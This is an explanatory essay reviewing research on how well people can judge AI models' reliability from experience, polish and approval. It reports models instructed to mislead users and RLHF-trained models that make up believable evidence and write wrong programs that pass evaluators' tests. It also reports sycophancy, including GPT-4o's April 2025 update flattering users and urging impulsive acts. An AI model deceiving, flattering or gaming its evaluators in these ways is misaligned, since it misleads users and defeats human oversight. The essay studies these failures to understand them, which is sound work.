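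In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the student gave a final answer and saw the correct one. In the fifth, the model always disagreed with the student on a question the student had felt unsure about. The researchers recorded how often students adopted the model's answer.

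A second experiment, with 128 students, followed the same procedure but never showed them the correct answers. Because the two experiments took place at different times, the researchers ran a third, with 420 students, and randomly decided who would see the answers. They also made persuasion harder. The last question was now one that each student had answered correctly, with confidence averaging 95 percent across students, and the model always argued for the wrong answer.

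| Share of students who adopted the model's answer in the last conversation | Model previously always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, correct answers shown | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, correct answers not shown | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, correct answers shown | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3, correct answers not shown | 38% | – | 48% |

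(The figures for Experiment 3 leave out students who got only a one-line hint from the model. The difference between 38 and 48 percent could easily be chance.)

Students who saw the correct answers learned which models to rely on, though not as much as they might have from four errors in a row. In the first experiment, students in the always-wrong group rated the model's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most of them still adopted its answer on the next question. When students didn't see the correct answers, the model's record had no detectable effect on how often they followed it in the last conversation.

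Students did notice some falsehoods without help. In the third experiment, when students who never saw the answers disagreed with the model in one of the first four conversations, it persuaded them 81 percent of the time if it was right and 48 percent if it was wrong. Yet this resistance did not make them warier of the model later. Jones and colleagues suggest that students may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

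The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The participants were adults recruited online, and all of them saw the correct answers. In the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, participants who disagreed with the adviser switched to GPT-5's answer 83 percent of the time and to a human's 50 percent of the time. Trust in the model started so high that it had little room to grow, and it fell mainly when people saw the model fail. So a user who still trusts a model after a month may have learned that it is reliable, or may never have found out about its mistakes.

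Students also learned little from the correct answers about why the model was wrong. In the first experiment, the always-wrong group rated honest error and deliberate instructions to mislead about equally plausible, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The model had in fact been instructed to mislead.

The experiments probably understate what a motivated user could learn. Nobody earned more for accurate answers, and each person had only five short conversations in one session. The model was also instructed to argue, and people might find its ordinary, unintended errors easier or harder to spot.

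### Learning to resist bad advice

An earlier experiment gives more reason for hope. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people, 888 of whom took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Of these, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers could earn money for correct answers, and human persuaders could earn money when quiz takers chose the answers they were assigned to promote. The persuader was randomly assigned the right or wrong answer for each question, so nearly every quiz taker with a persuader got both good and bad advice from the same source.

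Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 89 percent of the time when it was right and 46 percent of the time when it was wrong. Their compliance with misleading advice fell by 1.58 percentage points per question, or about 14 points over the quiz, while their compliance with truthful advice fell by only 0.45 points per question, which could be chance. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 found similar declines of 1.29 and 0.43 points per question. Compliance with human persuaders did not fall significantly for either kind of advice.

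If the quiz takers had simply become suspicious of Claude, they should have started rejecting its good advice as well. They may instead have become better at telling good advice from bad. Another possibility is that they did become more suspicious, but that this affected their answers only when they already had some reason to doubt what Claude told them. There is evidence of general suspicion too. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80 percent confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it, their overall compliance with Claude dropped from 72.6 to 60.5 percent. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. (Liu and colleagues had not planned these analyses in advance, and they mention Claude's repetitive rhetoric as another possible reason for the decline.)

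The quiz takers probably had an advantage over the students in the other experiments, because they knew more of the answers. People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent right, whereas the students' 49 percent was no better than guessing. Someone who knows most of the answers can catch a model's errors without being told about them. The pooled estimates from the experiments by Jones and colleagues fit this explanation. True answers were about 1 percentage point more persuasive than false ones for people who were 50 percent confident in their own view, but about 17 points more for people who were 90 percent confident.

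A user's own knowledge can partly replace feedback. An experienced editor who gives a model familiar manuscripts can learn a good deal about how it edits. But people can be confident and wrong, as students were in 45 percent of the answers they gave with at least 90 percent confidence. Users also have the most to gain from a model's judgment on questions where they know less than it does, and a model that does well on familiar questions may not do as well on those.

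### Looking for the answer oneself

Users who get no feedback can look for it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. Its studies are part of research on scalable oversight, the study of how people can check models more capable than themselves.

In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They could talk to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and knew that it was usually but not always right. The researchers had picked the questions so that its initial answer was right on three of the four. Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55 to 71 percent, but they would have reached 75 percent by adopting all of its initial answers.

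The questioning had some value. On average, people multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Some caught the model contradicting itself. The half of participants who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers did better on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall.

The second study gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions from similar fields. For each one they gave an initial opinion, read an answer by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 was again right 75 percent of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written for checking its answer. Freelancers with the list got 73 percent right, and those without it got 74 percent. Neither group was more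 accurate than someone who simply accepted GPT-4's answers.

Their research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This happened even in a later group that earned a $15 bonus for nearly every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and confirming each one may make the conclusion seem sounder.

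Confirmation bias may not explain all of the errors. Ten other people who researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73 percent, so some questions may mislead any non-expert with a search engine. But two of the ten scored close to 90 percent, higher than all 106 people in the main study, so a skilled searcher could find most of the answers. Ten people are too few to show whether working without the model helped.

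### Impressions of a model that has been replaced

Experience teaches users about a particular model, and companies release new ones every few months. Jones and colleagues ran into this problem. They began with a February 2025 version of GPT-4.5, but OpenAI retired it before their last experiment, so they switched to an August 2025 version of GPT-5.

When defending a false answer, GPT-4.5 conceded in 4.6 percent of conversations, counting only the questions that the researchers also used with GPT-5. GPT-5 did not concede in any of its 702 conversations. It flattered people in 8 percent of conversations, compared with 40 percent for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and it made more misleading statements when defending a falsehood. A user who had learned that the model backs down when it is wrong might have taken GPT-5's persistence as a sign that it was right.

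Replacing models also limits how much evidence a user can collect. The manager who needed about 150 hires to tell an 80 percent success rate from a 70 percent one would have had just over five months between those two versions, and would have had to make nearly one hire a day. Most people make far fewer important decisions than that. Bad impressions also go out of date. Someone who gave up on a model after it botched a task may be avoiding a newer one that does the task well.

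An organisation can keep better records than a single user. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone checks individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people such as the system's developers look at many tasks together. Systemic oversight can reveal a gradual decline in performance that no single case would show. For example, a hospital could compare thousands of a model's diagnoses before and after an update. A patient sees only a few answers and can tell immediately how clear and assured each one sounds, but may never learn which of them were right.

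## How much of the impression of good judgment is fluency?

People are more likely to believe a statement that is easy to read, even when the ease comes from something irrelevant, such as the colour of the letters. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz asked 229 students to judge whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. The students called more statements true when the letters were blue or red, which stood out clearly on the white screen, than when they were green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read.

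Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. Its sources include readable handwriting and fonts, clear sound and a familiar accent, according to *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021). The best-studied source is repetition. In a 1977 experiment, people heard forty statements in each of two sessions, with twenty repeated in the second, and rated the repeated statements as more likely to be true. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled the research on repetition and found a medium-sized effect of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, depending on the measure. A later analysis by Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) covered 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The effect of colour was much smaller, at about 0.13 standard deviations, so ease of reading alone may change a reader's opinion only slightly.

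### From "is this sound?" to "does this read well?"

Fluency may pass for good judgment through attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. Suppose a manager asks a model how to move the company's customer records to a new database. The manager wants to know whether the plan is sound, but judging that takes knowledge of how such moves go wrong, while anyone can tell at once whether the plan reads well. According to Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, people can feel how easily they are taking something in but seem unable to tell where the ease comes from. The manager may therefore mistake the ease of reading good sentences for a sign that the plan is sound, and conclude that the model has good judgment.

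Warning people that a statement is false may not stop it from seeming true later. In a 1992 experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, researchers told participants that everything they heard from speakers of one sex was false. Participants later called those statements true more often than new ones, apparently because they had forgotten the source while the statements still felt familiar.

The link between ease and belief can change with experience, though. In a 2007 study, Unkelbach trained people on statements they knew to be true or false, and made all the easy-to-read ones false. Afterwards they trusted hard-to-read statements more. He concluded that people normally believe fluent statements because experience has taught them that fluency and truth go together. If so, the reliability of the habit depends on the experience that taught it.

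### Why good prose used to mean more

Among people, good prose took effort and usually some knowledge of the subject. Suppose that half of all advice is sound, and that writers polish 80 percent of the sound advice but only 30 percent of the unsound. Out of 100 pieces, 40 sound ones and 15 unsound ones are polished, so a reader who trusts polished advice is right 73 percent of the time. Now suppose that a machine polishes 95 percent of both kinds. Polished advice is then sound only half the time, like advice in general. (The figures are invented.)

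Economists call a sign of this kind a costly signal, following Michael Spence's work in the 1970s. It is informative as long as capable people can produce it more easily than others. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines what happened to one such signal on Freelancer.com, where programmers apply for small coding jobs with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18, mostly for how closely each one addressed the job it was for.

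Before ChatGPT's release, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as a $25.67 price cut. By the spring and summer of 2024, it helped only as much as a $14.85 cut. Proposals written with the platform's own AI tool scored 11.88 on average, compared with 5.16 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and those that workers spent longer on scored lower. The time a worker spent on an application still predicted whether that worker, once hired, would finish the job with a five-star rating, but the proposal's score no longer did.

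Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. Employers in that market hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often than before, and workers from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often.

This is good evidence that writing lost value as a sign of effort, but it is only indirect evidence about polish. Before ChatGPT, employers would pay more for tailored proposals, but Galdin and Silbert could not detect any willingness to pay for general features such as clear English, a professional tone and mentions of relevant experience. Employers began to discount the proposals within months, so people can stop relying on a cue that has become unreliable. However, these employers could compare dozens of applicants and see how the job turned out, which most people who ask a model for advice cannot do.

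### What readers make of machine prose

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, tested whether readers could tell polished fabrications from polished true text. Eighty-one people with no expertise in the topics each rated three short academic summaries, on silk, matcha and quantum computing, from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The fabrications, which included an invented "Hua Dynasty", matched the true summaries in length and tone. When the summaries carried no label, the fabrications averaged 6.28 and the true summaries 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .43). One participant reported judging accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed".

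The comparison is weaker than it looks because only one true summary, on quantum computing, appeared without a label, and different people rated the unlabelled fabrications about silk and matcha. If claims about quantum computing sound less believable than claims about tea, the difference in topic could have hidden some ability to spot fabrications. Every summary was also well written, so the experiment did not measure how much clumsier prose would have lowered the ratings.

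Readers were much better at telling true summaries from fabrications when Zhang and colleagues added a sidebar showing how many of a summary's claims had support. With the sidebar, true summaries averaged 8.08 and fabrications 3.93. The researchers set the sidebar by hand so that it was always right, which means the result shows how much readers could gain from a perfect checker.

In one set of experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 people estimated how likely it was that a model's answers to test and trivia questions were correct. Each participant saw a long explanation (typically about 60 to 115 words) for some questions, a short one (about 24 to 34 words) for others, and for the rest only a statement of how sure the model was. They were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra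 text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Length differs from fluency, since a long explanation takes more work to read. People may have taken length as a sign of knowledge or effort. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, are also old now, and explanations from newer ones may be a better or worse guide to whether the answer is right.

Even people whose task is to find errors can judge answers by their form. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators assess answers from several unnamed models over three rounds. The evaluators often confused criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. The researchers changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so it is hard to tell how much the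 difficulty of the material contributed to this decline in judgment. But the evaluators' confusion suggests that asking people to rate clarity and correctness separately will not reliably stop one from influencing the other.

Machine rewriting can make a text seem more credible while removing much of its information. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) had Gemini 3.0 Flash rewrite texts 100 times in succession, asking each time for the important parts, and then prepare a version for a human reader. The study showed either the originals or the rewritten versions to about 200 people for each kind of text.

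| Text and measure | Original | After the rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious text on sweeteners, credibility (1–7) | 3.78 | 4.42 |
| Assertive text on sweeteners, credibility (1–7) | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| News story about libraries, facts recalled (out of 4) | 3.24 | 1.69 |
| News story about libraries, sufficiency of information (1–7) | 3.49 | 2.86 |

Readers of the news story could hardly recall facts that the rewriting had deleted, but they noticed that something was missing. In other texts, readers noticed a loss of balance and genuine feeling. The higher credibility did not make readers of the rewritten sweetener texts more willing to use sweeteners. Since the rewriting changed the content as well as the style, the gain in credibility may have come partly from what the model left out.

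### Separating polish from soundness

To find out how much of an impression is fluency, a researcher has to vary wording and soundness independently. Take the plan for moving customer records. In the sound version, the company keeps the old database until someone has checked the new one. In the unsound version, it deletes the old database first. The researcher writes each version twice, once in smooth prose and once in plain, slightly clumsy prose that makes the same claims in the same order. Each reader sees one of the four texts, chosen at random, and rates the soundness of the plan from 0 to 100. Suppose the average ratings come out like this:

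| | Polished wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plan | 80 | 60 |
| Unsound plan | 70 | 50 |

Polished wording adds 20 points to a plan's rating, raising the sound plan from 60 to 80 and the unsound plan from 50 to 70. Soundness adds 10 points, whether the wording is polished or plain. Readers detect the flaw, but they still rate the polished unsound plan 10 points higher than the plain sound one.

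Everyday experience can also mislead. In the example, someone who had seen only sound plans in polished wording and unsound plans in plain wording would rate the first kind 80 and the second 50. They might feel able to recognise a good plan, even though two-thirds of the 30-point gap would come from the wording.

If the unsound plan instead scored 75 when polished and 30 when plain, while the sound plan stayed at 80 and 60, soundness would add 30 points in plain prose but only 5 in polished prose. Polish would then be hiding the flaw as well as raising the ratings. Clear writing could also make a flaw easier to see, especially for an expert.

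The test is easy to get wrong. Cutting "probably" to smooth a sentence changes the advice, so an expert should confirm that both wordings say the same thing. The wordings should also be about equal in length, given what Steyvers and colleagues found. To separate the effect of wording from that of subject matter, the researcher needs many plans on different topics, each in all four versions. Somebody also has to know which plans are sound without relying on how they read, for example because the researcher planted a known flaw.

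If individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment in which each reader rates one plan would need about 126 readers for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point effect of soundness. It would need about 500 for the same chance of detecting that polish shrinks this effect by 10 points. Even a large experiment would not yield a universal figure for how much of the impression is fluency, because the answer depends on how clumsy the plain version is, how serious the flaw is and how much the readers know.

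### Measuring whether ratings separate good from bad

The crossed design shows what affects the ratings, and a second measure shows how well they separate good decisions from bad ones. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, 2026) propose this measure for social simulations in which language models play people and explain their choices. They worry that researchers will accept an invalid decision because the explanation sounds plausible.

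Their measure is 1 − AUC. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen valid decision gets a higher plausibility rating than a randomly chosen invalid one. The measure is 0 if valid decisions always get higher ratings, and 0.5 if the ratings do no better than chance. Above 0.5, the ratings are misleading, because invalid decisions tend to look more plausible than valid ones.

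If we treat the four ratings in the table as belonging to four separate plans, there are four ways to pair a sound plan with an unsound one. The sound plan has the higher rating in three of them: 80 against 70, 80 against 50, and 60 against 50. AUC is therefore 0.75 and the measure is 0.25. The single error is in the fourth pair, where a plain sound plan is rated 60 and a polished unsound one is rated 70.

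Taillandier and colleagues give no data for their measure, but Steyvers and colleagues report the AUC for how well readers' confidence separated models' right answers from wrong ones. With the models' ordinary explanations, it was 0.59 to 0.60, so 1 − AUC was about 0.40, not far from the 0.50 expected from guessing. The models' internal probabilities did better, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about the models' reliability that readers did not get from the explanations.

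Readers may score poorly because they don't know enough, so a poor score alone doesn't show that fluency misled them. When people saw only an answer and a statement of how sure the model was, AUC was 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With long explanations it was 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. These readers did badly even when there was almost no prose to impress them. To show that fluency is to blame, a researcher would have to find that the same readers judge plain versions more accurately than polished ones.

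AUC also doesn't change when polish raises every score equally. If every plan is polished and readers give each one 20 extra points for it, their ranking stays the same. They will pick the better of two plans as often as before, but they may accept a plan that they should have rejected.

One safeguard is to judge what a model does separately from how it explains itself. Taillandier and colleagues suggest evaluating simulated agents by records of their actions, such as payments and votes, without reading their explanations. They also suggest changing one fact, such as a price, to see whether the agent's decision shifts in the direction theory predicts. Similarly, a user can test the app before reading the model's summary of it, or ask for the plan again with one important condition changed.

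Replacing the reader with an automatic checker does not necessarily help. Zhang and colleagues built a working version of their sidebar's score, which counts supporting sources and checks whether the model gives consistent answers. On 200 answers, its AUC for detecting fabrications was only 0.535, where 0.5 is chance. Counting sources can also mislead because popular misconceptions have plenty of them.

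### When good prose is a good sign

Defenders of fluency can reply that it often accompanies quality. Reber and Unkelbach argue that people are justified in using fluency as a cue to truth if most of the statements they meet are true. In their example, 90 percent of familiar statements are true, and a person calls 60 percent of them true regardless of whether they are true. The person is right 58 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), which is better than chance.

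But the calculation assumes that false statements become fluent as easily as true ones. If they do, someone who believed every familiar statement would be right 90 percent of the time, but fluency would add nothing to what they could have concluded from the source's record. The example therefore supports trusting a mostly truthful source more than it supports trusting fluency.

Reber and Unkelbach make a stronger argument from coherence. True statements have to fit together, and experiments with groups of words suggest that people process coherent material more easily even when they don't notice the coherence. A plan may be hard to follow because a step is missing, and the reader is then right to be suspicious. Clarity also makes advice more useful, since a manager who misreads clumsy instructions could delete the wrong database. Some of the 20 points for polish would therefore be deserved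 if readers in the crossed experiment were rating how useful the advice was to them, but none would be if they were rating whether the plan was sound.

Good prose may help a reader choose between models, because models that write better may also tend to reason better. It is much less useful for deciding which of one model's answers to trust, because the model can write bad answers just as smoothly, and training on human approval may reward it for doing so.

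## What happens to the impression when models are trained on human approval?

Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. A user who admires such a model is reacting to answers that training has shaped to please people. The admiration may still be deserved, since people often have good reasons for liking an answer, but it is weaker evidence of quality than it would be if nobody had trained the model to win approval.

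### How RLHF works

A developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text, and first trains it on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of its answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Training needs far more ratings than people could supply, so the developer uses their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. In the most widely used version, the gap between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer answer A to answer B:

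P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A is 50 percent if the two answers' scores are equal and about 73 percent if A leads by one point. In the last step, the main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the main model from drifting too far from its starting point.

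*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and how the reward model scores it. Training directly improves only the reward model's score.

### Which errors survive

Suppose a model drafts 100 answers, 40 of them correct, and raters approve of 36 of the correct answers and 15 of the wrong ones. Approval is then a useful sign, because 71 percent of the approved answers are correct, compared with 8 percent of the rejected ones. Now suppose training works perfectly and the model gives only the kinds of answers that raters approve of. Its accuracy rises from 40 to 71 percent, but raters now approve of everything, so their approval no longer helps anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. The remaining errors are all ones the raters failed to notice,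 and a user who judges as the raters did will miss them too.

In this example, training only filters the answers. Real training can also change them, and if making a wrong answer convincing is easier than correcting it, the model may end up right less than 71 percent of the time.

### When raters favour agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when this kind of training increases sycophancy, which is telling people what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. The paper studies one form, agreement with a user's false belief. In its idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly training pushes towards high scores, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

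Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20 percent of the time before training, and agreeing answers always score one point higher than correcting ones. Training then raises the share of agreeing answers to 40 percent if β is 1, and to 65 percent if β is 2. If correcting answers score one point higher instead, agreement falls to 8 percent when β is 1. The same procedure can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on what the reward model learned from the raters.

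Shapira and colleagues also checked how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They added a user's wrong guess to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. The researchers also had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score. Increasing the number of candidates made agreement more common on those prompts but less common on the others, so selection for approval improved honesty on most prompts. These questions had known answers, though, and raters may find it harder to reward honesty in personal advice.

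Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. They have not tested this, but a chatbot's thumbs-up button collects ratings from the same person who wrote the prompt.

### Does approval training make errors more convincing?

Wen and colleagues tested whether people become worse at judging a model's output after the model is trained with RLHF. In two of the three set-ups, the model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the third, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. After RLHF, they approved more of the model's output in all three set-ups, although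 its correctness hardly improved.

| Set-up | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained on ratings of this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

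(The two simple tests stood in for human approval, because the students mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.)

Before RLHF, the model often contradicted itself when arguing for wrong answers. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more believable. Its programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

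The results on questions have not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the passages very short during training. They estimate that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model did not see the passages at all. Under these conditions, a model has little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound correct.

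Chandna and colleagues repeated the first set-up with full passages, a newer model and prompts that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique, Wen's team said that many companies also have to cut long texts, and that withholding the passage imitated real raters, who have no time to check a long document. This is a reasonable defence of studying such conditions, but the original paper had not mentioned them. The critics did not repeat the human evaluations, so they cannot say whether the remaining errors had become more convincing. They also did not retrain the programming model, whose training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions,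 but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the programming result.

The question-answering figures are therefore poor evidence about RLHF in general. They may be better evidence about cases where neither the model nor the rater can work out the answer, which are common when people ask for advice.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

Raters may also approve of an answer because they don't yet know its consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant. One learned from ratings of the conversation alone, and the other from ratings that also reflected whether the product turned out to meet the customer's needs. Another language model played the customer and supplied these ratings.

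Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one version or the other to shop for products with hidden features. A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution and have to ask the assistant which ones had it. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
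|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At first, people rated the two assistants almost equally, even though one left its users worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. That assistant's immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how much shoppers benefited, but the other's did. How well a good first impression indicated benefit therefore depended on how the developers had trained the model, which shoppers couldn't know. The experiment made shoppers unusually dependent on the assistant, because it was their only source of information about the hidden features.

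### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced a similar problem when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it trains its models on several rewards at once, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". That was an early assessment, and the company did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

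The new version did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of prompts, and in A/B tests, where a small number of users tried it and seemed to like it. Expert testers then talked with the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", which it says involve "an element of judgment and taste". Some testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but according to OpenAI they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. None of the company's release checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update because the users who tried it had seemed to like it.

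The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It said the release was "the wrong call" and promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns like the testers' block a release even when A/B results look good.

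The episode is evidence both for and against trusting impressions. The users' approval was misleading, but some testers felt an unease they could not fully explain, and it pointed to a real fault. The testers were better placed to judge because they were experienced model designers who knew how OpenAI wanted its models to behave, and because they were assessing the model rather than relying on it for advice. A user who gets an encouraging reply about a personal plan may think the plan is good, but a tester who tries many plans can notice that the model encourages all of them.

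Reporters have since disputed how vague the testers' unease was. Hill and Valentino-DeVries investigated the episode for the *New York Times* in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. In the *Khaleej Times* reprint, a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone recalls that the new version seemed off to the team, too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* adds that the restored version also had problems with sycophancy.

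If the employees are right, at least some testers had diagnosed the fault, and the release is mainly an example of managers overruling a stated objection. That would make it weaker evidence for the value of unexplained taste. If OpenAI's account is right, the testers' unease was a useful warning but gave the company little idea what to look for.

### Do people prefer models that flatter them?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds.

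Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the two experiments for which Cheng and colleagues give percentages, participants also trusted the sycophantic model's competence 6 to 8 percent more and its integrity 6 to 9 percent more, and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic model felt 25 percent more in the right about the conflict than the others did and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship.

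In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues reported that participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "honest", and that people mentioned objectivity about equally often whichever model they had used. A user's feeling that a model is impartial is therefore poor evidence that it is.

The style of the replies does not explain these results. Cheng and colleagues compared warm, human-like replies with neutral, machine-like ones and found no significant difference in how right people felt or how highly they rated the reply's quality. Telling participants that a reply came from a person made them trust it more, but did not change how strongly sycophancy affected their view of the conflict.

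The comparison may exaggerate people's taste for flattery. In the live experiment, the researchers instructed the other model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". There was no neutral model to compare, so people may have disliked the condemnation more than they liked the praise. Nobody had established that these participants were in the wrong, so the model that took their side may sometimes have been right. The gap in their quality ratings was also modest, at about half a point on a seven-point scale, but a consistent preference of that size may be enough to influence a reward model that learns from many such ratings.

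### Is a sense of wrongness more informative?

The GPT-4o episode suggests people should take their unease about a model more seriously than their admiration. Training on approval produces admiration whether or not an answer is good, so admiration is weak evidence of quality. Training removes faults only when raters notice them and mark the answer down. Someone who still feels an answer is wrong may have noticed something the raters missed.

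Suppose that 100 of a trained model's 1,000 answers contain a serious fault. Training has removed most of the obvious faults, so a careful reader feels uneasy about only 20 of the 100. The reader also feels uneasy about 18 of the 900 sound answers. An answer that feels wrong has a 53 percent chance of being faulty, compared with 10 percent for answers in general. An answer that feels fine still has an 8 percent chance, so the reader's comfort is very weak evidence that an answer is sound.

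This advantage depends on false alarms being rare. If the reader felt uneasy about 180 of the sound answers, only 10 percent of the answers that felt wrong would be faulty, and the unease would not help identify them. The GPT-4o episode does not show whether false alarms are rare. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, but it does not say how often testers felt uneasy about versions that turned out well. People also remember the testers' unease in this episode because something went wrong afterwards.

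OpenAI's statement that the testers had not identified sycophancy weakens the argument further. Some testers were worried about tone and style, and a harmless change in tone could have caused a similar feeling. Their unease could justify delaying the release to investigate, but OpenAI could not tell from it alone whether the model was harmful or just unfamiliar.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated replies lower when told they were wrong, including in scenarios where most outside judges thought so too. An honest answer can feel wrong because it is unwelcome, which is a common source of false alarms. Unease is therefore more trustworthy when the person has no stake in the answer, as when a tester reads advice meant for someone else. A user who dislikes a model's criticism could ask a friend to read the exchange, preferably without saying whose conduct it concerns.

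Unease also becomes less useful if developers train on it. The testers' reactions to GPT-4o were informative partly because OpenAI used them to review a finished model. If testers' ratings became a reward, training would teach the model to avoid whatever made them uneasy. Some real faults would disappear, but the testers would not be able to sense the ones that remained.

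## Can people recognise judgment better than their own?

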